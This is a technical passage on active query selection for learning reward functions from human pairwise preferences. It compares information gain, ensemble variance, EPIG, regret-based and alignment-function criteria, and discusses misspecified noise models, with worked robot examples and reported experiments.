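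"Ensemble variance" can refer to several scores. Shin and colleagues, following Christiano and colleagues, use the variance of the votes, $v(1-v)$. With two options, this ranks questions in the same order as vote entropy. It is also coarse. Seven networks can split only 7–0, 6–1, 5–2 or 4–3, so many questions in a large pool will have the same score.

In tests on 16 datasets of recorded robot and control behaviour, vote variance led to better final performance than information gain on ten and worse on six when both used ensembles. This is weak evidence about human preferences because each result averages only three runs. The simulated user also always chose the option with the higher true reward, which is the only case where votes measure information correctly.

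A second kind of ensemble variance uses the predicted probabilities $p_m$ themselves. When they lie close together, the earlier approximation gives

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_m)}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} \text{ nats},$$

so ranking by variance alone leaves out the denominator and underrates one-sided questions. Predictions of 0.999 and 0.90 have almost the same variance as predictions of 0.55 and 0.45, but the first pair is worth 0.048 bits and the second 0.007. A rare answer that one model considers a hundred times as likely as another does is strong evidence when it comes, even though the models' probabilities differ by only 0.05 or so from their mean.

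A system can also choose the comparison with the largest variance in predicted reward gaps, $\sigma^2$. This rule leaves out $p(1-p)$, whereas single-model entropy leaves out $\sigma^2$. With a linear reward, doubling every feature difference quadruples $\sigma^2$, so the rule always favours the more extreme version of a comparison, even when everyone would give the same answer. The rule works when the answers to all the candidate comparisons are about equally predictable.

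### The largest predicted gap

The last shortcut reverses uncertainty sampling by selecting the pair with the largest predicted reward difference, $|\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)|$, whose answer the system is most confident about. Shen and colleagues note that such rules are useful for finding good examples rather than classifying everything correctly, and researchers have tried this one in language-model training. In the example on the plane, it repeatedly compared the extreme points with many others, which explored widely but risked wasting answers on obvious choices.

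The rule can agree with information gain when the available contrasts are all small. For two options that differ in one feature whose weight is fairly well known, information gain increases with the predicted log-odds up to about 2.4, so the largest gap is the right choice within that range. Beyond it, information gain falls quickly, and at log-odds of 10 an answer provides only about 1 per cent of the maximum.

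The table shows all these scores for the four queries compared earlier and a fifth, E. It also shows the probability that the person picks the first option under each of the two equally likely hypotheses. The predicted gap is the absolute value of the average log-odds, and the entropies and information gain are in bits.

| Query | Predictions | Answer entropy | Volume removal | Vote entropy | Variance of predictions | Predicted gap | Expected information gain |
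|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | no preference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0004 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.51, 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0003 |

Answer entropy and volume removal give B the same score as A and E, and the vote gives B the same score as E. The largest-gap rule would choose D. Only the variance of the predictions ranks all five comparisons correctly here.

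### The noisy-block experiment

Houlsby and colleagues tested whether these differences matter when a system learns from data. They had each method choose points to label from a fixed pool, then measured how accurately the resulting model classified separate test data.

They designed three artificial datasets to be difficult. The first had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the two classes, the second had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and the third was a checkerboard with separate patches of each class. They also used eight standard classification datasets, on subjects such as cancer, wine and hard-to-distinguish letters, and three regression datasets converted into preference tasks.

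The experiments compared BALD with random selection, maximum entropy sampling, voting committees of 2 and 100 models, and the Informative Vector Machine. They also included a support vector machine designed to shrink the set of classifiers consistent with the labels, two methods that chose labels to reduce expected classification losses, and one that directly minimised the expected error on the data.

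Maximum entropy sampling did badly on the dataset with the noisy block because it had no way to detect that the labels in that block were permanently unpredictable. The committees also failed on this dataset, because their votes contain no estimate of noise. On the checkerboard, which has no noise, maximum entropy sampling is equivalent to BALD and performed equally well.

It also matched BALD on many of the real datasets, and Houlsby and colleagues conclude from this that those datasets are mostly free of noise. Because they infer the low noise from the match itself, the real datasets are consistent with the explanation but do not test it independently. The artificial data are a better test because the researchers controlled where the noise was.

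For classification, they counted how many more labels each rival needed than BALD to reach 97.5 per cent of the performance achieved with the whole pool. On average, every rival needed more. The closest was one of the methods based on expected losses, which needed a median of 1.4 extra labels, but it took much longer to run and had access to the test inputs. Maximum entropy sampling and the committees were also close, though both needed more labels than BALD throughout the middle half of their results. For ordinary classification data, then, ignoring noise increased the number of labels needed, but often only slightly.

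On the preference tasks, BALD clearly beat random selection and was among the best methods. But the preferences did not come from people, so the experiment does not show how much BALD gains when noise comes from human indecision. BALD occasionally chose poorly at the very start. Houlsby and colleagues suspect they fixed settings such as the model's smoothness too early, and suggest choosing the first few points at random.

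### When a cheaper score is good enough

The loss from using answer entropy has a simple upper limit. Write $N(Q)$ for the expected choice noise of a question. Let $Q^*$ be the question with the highest information gain and $Q_H$ the one with the highest answer entropy. Then

$$I(Q^*)-I(Q_H) = \underbrace{H(y \mid Q^*)-H(y \mid Q_H)}_{\text{at most zero}} + N(Q_H)-N(Q^*) \;\le\; N(Q_H)-N(Q^*).$$

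The system therefore loses at most the difference in noise between the two questions. If all candidates have about the same noise, answer entropy is nearly as good as the full score, even if that noise is high.

In the speed example, if the two speeds in every pair differ by at least 2 m/s, each question has at most about 0.12 bits of expected choice noise. Choosing by answer entropy then loses at most about 0.12 bits of information compared with the best question, which provides 0.98 bits. That limit no longer holds if the pool also includes the comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 m/s, which has 0.81 bits of noise. Answer entropy takes little computation, and it is much safer to use if the designer can keep pairs of nearly identical options out of the pool.

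The same limit is less reassuring late in learning, when the best remaining question may provide only 0.01 bits of information. A pair that the person decides consistently 92 per cent of the time has 0.40 bits of noise and a near-tie has almost 1 bit, so differences in noise can be much larger than differences in information. Because committee votes assume no noise, they need the stricter condition that every plausible set of weights should predict the answer with near certainty.

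Dropping the noise term saves almost no computation for a system that already has posterior samples, because it has to compute the same choice probabilities for either score. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal and information gain have the same order of computational complexity. Training one model instead of an ensemble saves much more, and the system can still estimate the missing $\sigma^2$ from the features in that model's last layer, as Shen and colleagues do with D-optimality.

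## What happens when the assumed noise is wrong?

A system that scores queries by expected information gain uses the choice model twice, first to predict how informative each query would be and then to update on the answer with Bayes' rule. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model therefore harms active learning in two ways, because the learner collects poor data and then misinterprets them. A system that asks random questions also misinterprets the answers, but the wrong model doesn't affect which data it collects.

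### A misjudged rationality coefficient

Suppose the robot considers every preferred speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely, and assumes $\beta = 10$ when its user has $\beta = 1$. It can ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 m/s, or 2 with 4 m/s. It calculates an expected information gain of 0.88 bits for the close pair and 0.87 for the wide pair, so it asks about the close pair. With the user's actual $\beta$, the expected gain is only 0.19 bits for the close pair and 0.76 for the wide pair.

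The update then makes things worse. If the user picks 5.1, the robot becomes 97 per cent sure that the preferred speed is above 5 m/s, when it should be 72 per cent sure. A user who prefers 3 m/s would still give this answer 31 per cent of the time. The robot would then cut the probability density at 3 m/s by a factor of about 1,500, when the correct factor is 1.6.

The average change in the log density at the user's true preferred speed measures the damage. Averaged over all plausible users, this change equals the expected information gain when the choice model is right, but the average can be negative when the model is wrong. The table gives all gains in bits.

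| Speeds compared | Assumed $\beta$ | True $\beta$ | Gain the robot expects | Actual average gain | Gain with the right $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 | −2.22 | 0.19 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A robot that overestimates the user's reliability ends up worse informed after the close comparison than if it had never asked. The wide comparison does less harm because even a user with $\beta = 1$ rarely gets it wrong. A robot that underestimates reliability gains more information than it predicts from either comparison, though less than it could. It would also choose 2 against 4 m/s over the close pair, but this loses almost no information because the two comparisons are about equally informative for a user with $\beta = 10$. It needs more answers to become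 equally confident.

Assuming too low a $\beta$ is not always safe, though, because the best query for a very noisy person can be worthless for one who never errs.

### Experiments with the wrong β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain the asymmetry with three results. If a person never errs, the true reward function fits their answers at least as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the system assumes. A higher assumed $\beta$ makes the system more confident. And if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They advise guessing low when a good estimate of $\beta$ isn't available.

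In their simulations, a system tracked 1,000 candidate reward functions for moving around a grid of coloured cells, and received five pieces of feedback. One version assumed $\beta = 1$, another was given the true value, and a third estimated $\beta$ beforehand from feedback on four known reward functions. When the feedback was very noisy, the third version did about as well as the one given the true value, and much better than the one that assumed $\beta = 1$. The questions were chosen at random, so a wrong $\beta$ could harm the updates but not the choice of questions.

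In a further experiment, Ghosal and colleagues separately tested the effects of using the correct $\beta$ values to choose what to ask for and to update on the response. The system chose by information gain whether to ask for a comparison, a demonstration or an emergency stop, for which the simulated person had a $\beta$ of 10, 0.1 and 1 respectively. It had the correct values for choosing, for updating, for both or for neither, and used a default of 1 where it lacked them. The values used for choosing mattered a great deal, because the default made comparisons look much less reliable than they were. In another set-up, where the default overstated the reliability of all three kinds of feedback, the values used for updating mattered instead.

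Seven people also each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, and estimating $\beta$ helped with these. It helped especially when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It did no harm with comparisons alone, but people answered these almost perfectly, so there was little to correct. The evidence that estimating $\beta$ helps a system that only asks for comparisons therefore comes from simulations.

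No value of $\beta$ correctly describes some human errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as considering only the next few steps. The robot lost far more accuracy when it treated them all as Boltzmann choosers with $\beta = 10$ than when it knew their biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging, because the inferred rewards improved as the model of the person improved in grid worlds and a lunar landing game.

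### Treating reliability as unknown

Instead of guessing $\beta$, a system can give it a probability distribution and update that too. $\beta$ is then a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the answers but isn't itself the target. Houlsby and colleagues give the criterion for this case, which averages over the nuisance parameter inside both entropies. Let $q_w = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \mid w}[S(\beta g_w)]$ be the probability that someone with weights $w$ picks the first option, averaged over the plausible values of $\beta$. Then

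$$I(w;y \mid Q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}_w[q_w]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(q_w)\big].$$

Doubt about $\beta$ now counts as choice noise. If the system wants to learn $\beta$ as well, the score becomes

$$I(w,\beta;y \mid Q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}_w[q_w]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{w,\beta}\big[h(S(\beta g_w))\big].$$

The formulas differ only in whether the system averages over $\beta$ before or after taking the second entropy. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) shows that the difference between the scores is the information the answer gives about $\beta$ once $w$ is known.

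In the next table, the robot again does not know whether its user likes or dislikes speed, and it assigns equal probability to $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Scores are in bits.

| Reward gap if the user likes speed | Gap if the user dislikes speed | Score if $\beta = 1$ is assumed | Information about $w$ | Information about $w$ and $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
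| +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The middle row could be the earlier pair in which the slow run also drops a plate. A system that chooses questions only for information about $w$ never asks about this pair. If the system is also meant to learn $\beta$, the pair is a useful test of the user's reliability, because a careful user almost never picks the run with the dropped plate, while a careless one picks it 43 per cent of the time.

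Systems that fix $\beta = 1$ and leave the length of $w$ free can still learn how reliable a person's answers are, because the length of $w$ reflects that reliability. A wrong fixed $\beta$ becomes a problem when something else sets the scale of $w$. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, for example, limits the length of $w$ to 1, so with a fixed $\beta$ the system can recognise unusually careless people but not unusually careful ones.

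A learner can be misled about a person's preferences if it doesn't also test how reliable their answers are. Sloman and colleagues simulated a preference task in which the target was a stable preference and the nuisance parameter was how accurately the person perceives the options. They drew 10,000 combinations of the two from the learner's own prior and asked the question most informative about the preference. In 25 per cent of cases, the answer would on average move the learner's beliefs away from the truth, even though the form of the choice model was correct. The questions most informative about the preference also revealed little about the nuisance parameter, which was easiest to learn from extreme questions. They suggest alternating between learning about the preference and learning about the nuisance parameter, but leave the rule for switching to later work.

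Researchers who test eyesight have long faced the same choice. Psi, a standard procedure described in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, selects the image expected to leave the least joint entropy over the threshold at which people start to see a difference and the slope. The slope plays the role of $\beta$ because it measures how sharply people's answers change around that threshold.

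### Noise that varies between questions and people

No single $\beta$ fits if people overlook some features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient in each query, and a feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the person's choice. The robot sets the coefficients before it asks, based on what it expects the person to attend to, and then picks the query that maximises mutual information as usual.

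Without such a correction, information gain overstates the value of pairs with large differences that cancel out. In the earlier choice between a much faster run and one that stays much further from the china, someone who only watches the speed would pick the faster run 92 per cent of the time. The robot would conclude that speed matters more to them than clearance, even though they had not considered clearance.

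Reliability also differs between people, and the more reliable person isn't always the better one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) considers teachers whose $\beta$ is known. If $A$ is slightly better than $B$, a perfect teacher always picks $A$ and never reveals how small the gap is, while a less reliable one sometimes picks $B$. This agrees with the best log-odds of about 2.4 for single-feature contrasts. By that figure, a pair with a gap of 0.24 would go to a teacher with $\beta = 10$, and a pair with a gap of 4.8 to one with $\beta = 0.5$. Barnett and colleagues warn against choosing teachers by volume removal, because a higher $\beta$ removes more volume whether or not the beliefs become more accurate.

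A system that assumes the same $\beta$ for everyone overestimates how much it will learn from asking careless people to compare options of similar value, and it updates too much on their mistakes. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) models differences in reliability, expertise and cost. Its algorithms for choosing whom to ask, and when, outperformed simpler baselines.

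### Lapses

People sometimes press the wrong button or look away, whatever the options are. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, add this to an information-based method for perception experiments. With probability $\lambda$ the answer ignores the question. For two options and an unbiased guess, the choice probability becomes

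$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = (1-\lambda)\,S(\beta g_w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes a lapse rate of 2 per cent for vision tests and notes that lapses show up with the weakest and strongest stimuli. In preference learning, the equivalent is a clear-cut comparison. Suppose two hypotheses predict log-odds of +10 and −10. Under the Boltzmann model, one accidental answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by 22,000, but including a 2 per cent lapse rate in the model reduces that factor to 99.

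Without a lapse term, information gain overrates extreme contrasts, especially when the system uses them to check for an unlikely preference. For a robot that assigned a 2 per cent probability to its user disliking speed, an extreme contrast had an information gain of 0.16 bits. A lapse rate of 2 per cent reduces this to 0.13 bits, and a rate of 10 per cent reduces it to 0.08 because most surprising answers are then slips.

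### Order effects

If people favour whichever option they see first, the log-odds become $\beta g_w + b$, where $b$ measures the strength of this bias. The bias matters most for near-ties. If a person picks the first option in a tie 80 per cent of the time, and the system corrects for a known $b$, an answer about a near-tie carries 64 per cent as much information about the gap as it would without the bias. If the system only randomises the order and ignores $b$, the figure drops to 41 per cent. If it neither corrects for $b$ nor randomises the order, it can mistake position bias for a preference.

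Recent measurements of position bias come from AI models that judge in place of people. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that models comparing audio clips showed more position bias when the clips were closer in quality. When asked which of two clips had the faster speech, one model picked the second clip in both orders in 49 per cent of cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of comparisons and found that position decided between 8 and 84 per cent of the items in a set, with a median of 40 per cent.

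Asking about each pair in both orders reveals position bias, but it requires a second answer. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this in two studies. The model judge favoured the second option in one and showed almost no net bias in the other, so a correction measured on one kind of question may not work for another. The same judge gave the same winner in 98.6 per cent of 493 repeated requests. Information gain calculations assume that the noise in each answer is independent, so they greatly overestimate the value of asking such a judge the same question again in the same order.

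### Choices that fit no single scale

Suppose people choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, each 73 per cent of the time. No assignment of one reward to each option can produce this cycle. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50–50 for every pair, so the fitted model treats people as indifferent even though they have a clear favourite in each. Until it reaches that fit, the system overestimates how informative comparisons among the three are, because it treats every answer as evidence about their positions on a single reward scale that cannot represent these preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

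Noise alone can make consistent preferences look cyclical in a small sample. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies of language models. Under any model with one ordering and the same independent noise throughout, a chooser that picks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ at least half the time must pick $A$ over $C$ at least as often as the more one-sided of those two choices. Every combination of language model and dataset violated this condition significantly. The test again covered only language models, so it does not show how often people violate the condition.

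Disagreement between people can mislead a system even more. In query B, one hypothesis gives the first option a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. If half the population fits each hypothesis and every answer comes from a different person, the answers are like fair coin tosses. But a system that assumes one shared $w$ multiplies its odds by 19 in favour of one hypothesis or the other after each answer. After 100 answers there is a 92 per cent chance of an uneven split, and after any uneven split the system assigns at least 99.7 per cent probability to one hypothesis for the whole population. Information gain overrates questions that divide people, because each answer is mainly evidence about the person who gave it.

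More comparisons do not necessarily solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator from finite data. Zhou and Biyik ran their main experiments with simulated labels that always favoured the higher reward, then trained reward models on crowd-sourced labels from many people. With the crowd-sourced labels, none of the methods they tested learned better from actively chosen queries than from random ones. All the methods also predicted these labels poorly, so the test does not show whether disagreement, careless answers or something else was responsible.

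### Choosing questions when the model may be wrong

Work on experimental design suggests changing the score itself. Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$. If $x$ ran from 0 to 4, maximizing information gain would place all the measurements at the two ends, where the curve has the same height. The fitted line would then be flat and miss the hump in between. Its average squared error would be 2.1, compared with 0.36 for the best straight line.

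One rule multiplies the information gain by a factor that penalises data unlike the cases the model will later be used on. On the curve, this rule predicted better than both plain information gain and random selection. A second version also favours points where the estimation error is likely to offset the error built into the model. It did best on the curve and in two further simulations, locating sound sources and tracking a drug in the blood. In those two simulations it also collected the least representative data of any method, so representative data cannot fully explain its better performance. All three tasks involve numerical measurements rather than choices.

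*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game against a worst-case opponent, who can distort the assumed model by a limited amount and concentrates on the experiments that look most informative. For preference queries, this would penalise a comparison like 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, whose high score depends on a large $\beta$. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function and scores experiments by the information gained under that update. This method performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

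## Is learning every reward parameter the right goal?

Even with the right model of human noise, a system that chooses questions by expected information gain can ask about things it will never need to know. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that people care about behaviour rather than exact weights, and that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a weight may matter for only a few trajectories, but uncertainty about it adds to the entropy of $w$ like uncertainty about any other weight, so the criterion values questions about it just as highly.

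Suppose the household robot is learning one weight for speed and one for distance from a sleeping cat. Each weight is +3 or −3 with equal probability, independently of the other, and $\beta = 1$. If two runs differ by one unit in just one of these features, the user's choice between them provides 0.72 bits about $w$, whichever feature it is. But once the robot is at work, every pair of runs it chooses between differs in speed, and only one pair in a hundred also differs in distance from the cat. Mutual information therefore gives the two questions the same score, even though the one about speed is far more useful for that work.

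Questions are wasted when they distinguish between reward functions that predict different answers to the available questions but lead to the same behaviour later. Ellis and colleagues also include in their objection the fact that many settings of a neural network can compute the same reward function, but this redundancy causes no waste. An answer depends on $w$ only through the rewards of the options shown, so it gives exactly as much information about the reward function as about $w$. No answer can tell equivalent settings apart, so they do not increase a question's mutual information.

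### Information about something else

One remedy is to keep mutual information but change its target. Let $Z$ be a quantity that depends on $w$ and that the system actually needs, such as which of two routes the user would prefer. The score becomes $I(Z;y \mid Q)$. *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* (2026), which applies this idea to the safety of rolling ships, notes in its derivation that

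$$I(Z;y \mid Q) \le I(w;y \mid Q).$$

The two are equal if, once $Z$ is known, $w$ gives no further information about the answer. The inequality limits each query's score but does not preserve the ranking of queries. *Optimal experimental design* warns that the best experiment for learning $Z$ can differ drastically from the best for learning all the parameters.

When $Z$ is a single number and the posterior is narrow and roughly Gaussian, the small-uncertainty formula gains just one factor:

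$$I(Z;y \mid Q) \approx \tfrac12\,\rho^2\sigma^2p(1-p) \text{ nats},$$

where $\rho$ is the posterior correlation between $Z$ and the log-odds of the answer. If $\rho = 0$, the question is worthless for learning $Z$, however much it would reveal about other things. For a robot that only needs the speed weight, and whose errors about the two weights are uncorrelated, this is true of any question about the cat alone.

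### Predicting later answers

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, choose as their target the label of a future input. For preferences, this is the answer $y_*$ to a test comparison $Q_*$, drawn from the situations in which the system will be used. Their score is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}\left[I(y;y_* \mid Q,Q_*)\right].$$

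To compute it, the system takes its posterior samples $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and estimates the joint probability of the two answers:

$$\bar p(y,y_*) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(y \mid Q,w_m)\,P(y_* \mid Q_*,w_m).$$

If knowing the answer to a candidate comparison wouldn't help the system predict the answer to a test comparison, the pooled prediction for both answers together equals the product of their separate pooled predictions. Mutual information measures how far the joint prediction departs from that product. The system repeats the calculation for each test comparison, so using 100 test comparisons takes roughly 100 times as much arithmetic as the standard score.

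For the robot with the cat, the question about speed has an EPIG of 0.56 bits, and the question about the cat has 0.0015 bits. These scores depend on how often each feature matters, but not on how much harm a mistake would do. However strongly the user feels about the cat, the question about it can't score more than 0.01 bits, because it helps with one comparison in a hundred and a two-option answer gives at most 1 bit.

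The difference between the two scores can be extreme in flexible models. Bickford Smith and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process in which distant points are almost independent. If a system measures the function at more and more points, increasingly far from the interval between 0 and 1, its information about the function grows without limit, while its information about the function's values inside that interval shrinks to zero.

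Bickford Smith and colleagues also found the problem in experiments. On an artificial classification task with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD kept choosing points at the extremes and did much worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. EPIG also beat BALD by a large margin at telling handwritten 1s from 7s when the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well when the system didn't know the true test distribution and drew its test inputs from the pool instead. None of these tasks involved preferences. The researchers also point out that in linear models, learning the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere.

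In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) compared the two scores on preference questions. A simulated clinician judged which of two Parkinson's patients had the better outcome, based on 13 symptoms and side effects. The goal was to choose between two drugs, so the system needed to know, for each kind of patient, the probability that the outcome under one drug would be preferable to the outcome under the other. A third criterion chose questions by how informative they were about this probability.

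All methods used the same Gaussian process model and started with the same 20 random comparisons. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated probability after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 runs.

| Difference between the drugs | Random questions | BALD | EPIG | Information about the treatment probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
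| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the drugs differed strongly, the targeted criterion's error was a fifth of EPIG's and a fourteenth of BALD's. EPIG's test comparisons were the same pairs of outcomes, but it selected comparisons for predicting the answer to each pair, whereas the treatment decision depends only on the average answer. By 150 comparisons, EPIG's error was nearly as low as the targeted criterion's, at 0.6 against 0.4, while BALD's was still 3.4. When the drugs had almost the same effects, the three criteria performed about equally well.

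### Telling good policies apart

A robot usually needs to act well rather than predict answers. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but the robot can move only four steps. Both of the plans that might be best collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn instead of all four foods.

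Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), samples reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, for each. Let $G(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$, the total reward it can expect. IDRL first finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that gives the most information about that difference:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big), \qquad Q = \arg\max_{Q'} I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y \mid Q'\big).$$

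Lindner and colleagues considered choosing queries by how much information they give about which policy is best, but this would require a probability distribution over all possible policies. The system would also put a lot of effort into distinguishing policies with almost the same return. Choosing queries for information about the difference in return between two policies avoids both problems. With a linear reward, this difference equals $w \cdot D$, where $D$ is the difference between the two policies' expected total features, so a rare feature can still matter if its weight might be very large.

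The benefit varied widely between tasks. In a driving simulator with a linear reward, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. In another task, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the policy fell short of the best one by 2.4 with IDRL, 13.3 with information gain about the reward and 11.8 with random questions. Information gain spread its questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL started with questions near the robot's starting position and moved away from it as the policy improved.

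Lindner and colleagues also trained neural network reward models on 1,400 simulated comparisons in each of eight standard control tasks. IDRL learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than random selection. Each IDRL run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the other methods, because it had to keep training the extra policies.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drop information and look for the most costly possible mistake. They describe preferences by a cost $c$, which the user wants to be low. For any weights $w$, let $\xi_w$ be the path with the lowest cost. If the robot learns $w$ when the truth is $w'$, its regret is the cost of its path relative to the best path:

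$$r(w,w') = \frac{c(\xi_w,w')}{c(\xi_{w'},w')}.$$

The method finds the two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, that maximize $P(w)P(w')\,[r(w,w')+r(w',w)]$, where $P$ is the current posterior, and asks the user to compare the best path for each. The score doesn't account for noise in the user's choices, but paths with high regret differ a lot in cost, so users can usually tell which they prefer.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain over ten simulated questions, with 200 repeats. In the basic driving task, with four features, maximum regret estimated the weights less accurately but led to equally good driving. In a version with more features, it led to better driving after ten questions. It did best in a mobile robot task with 19 weights, where it found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions.

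The regret rule's questions were also easier in the basic driving task, where the simulated user gave the correct answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. Part of the difference could come from the candidate paths, since the regret rule chose among optimal paths and information gain chose among random ones. But Wilde and colleagues report that the results in the driving tasks did not change when information gain was also given optimal paths. The regret rule's main practical limit is that it needs a planner that can find the optimal path for any weights.

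Other criteria score a query by the expected value of the resulting decision. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses the expected improvement in the final recommendation. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues show in *qEUBO* (2023) that if people never make mistakes, a system can find the best query by maximising the expected utility of the best option shown.

### Learning the reward up to equivalent behaviour

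Ellis and colleagues let the designer say what counts as a good enough match. An alignment function $f(R_w,R)$ gives a high value when the learned reward $R_w$ behaves like the person's true reward $R$, even if the weights differ. The aim is to choose $K$ questions so that, after the answers, reward functions drawn from the posterior match the true one as well as possible:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w \mid \mathcal{D}_K)}\big[f(R_w,R)\big],$$

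where $\mathcal{D}_K$ is the set of questions and answers.

The system can't compute this because it doesn't know $R$. Ellis and colleagues therefore replace $R$ with a second sample $w'$ from the same posterior, so that the system looks for answers that would make its plausible reward functions agree with each other. This assumes that some weights in the model predict the person's answers about as well as the true reward would. Choosing one question at a time then means maximising

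$$\sum_y \bar p(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid y,Q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big].$$

Like the original definition of information gain, this form needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate, and Bayes' rule again removes that need. After answer $y$, the probability of $w$ is its current probability times $P(y \mid Q,w)/\bar p(y)$, and the same holds for $w'$. The two updates put $\bar p(y)^2$ in the denominator, and one factor cancels with the $\bar p(y)$ in front:

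$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid Q,w)\,P(y \mid Q,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\bar p(y)}.$$

Both averages now use the current posterior, so the system can draw its samples once per question. The values of $f$ don't depend on the candidate either, so with 100 samples the system can compute $f$ for all 10,000 ordered pairs before it scores any candidates.

In the example of the robot with the cat, let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions agree on the sign of the speed weight and 0 otherwise, regardless of what they imply about the cat. Two randomly sampled reward functions currently agree half the time, so the average of $f$ is 0.50. An answer about speed raises the average to 0.91, while an answer about the cat leaves it at 0.50.

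Information gain about the parameters is a special case if $f$ may depend on the data. Set $f$ to $\log_2 P(w \mid y,Q)$, the logarithm of the probability that $w$ would have after the answer. This doesn't involve $w'$, so the average over $w'$ is just $\bar p(y)$, which cancels the denominator. The score becomes

$$\sum_y \mathbb{E}_w\big[P(y \mid Q,w)\log_2 P(w \mid y,Q)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(w \mid y,Q)\big].$$

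The current entropy of $w$ is the same for every candidate question, so this criterion ranks questions exactly as information gain does. Here $f$ no longer compares two reward functions, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge is a slight abuse of notation.

They tested three alignment functions. The log-likelihood version measures how probable each reward function makes the other's preferred choices on a set of test comparisons. The $\rho$-projection version turns each reward function into Boltzmann choice probabilities over a fixed set of trajectories and measures the distance between the two distributions. The third uses EPIC, a distance designed to ignore differences between reward functions that don't affect the best policy.

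In each experiment, the system asked questions in one setting and had to apply the learned reward in another. The simulated users followed the Boltzmann model, with $\beta$ set so that about 95 per cent of answers favoured the option with the higher reward.

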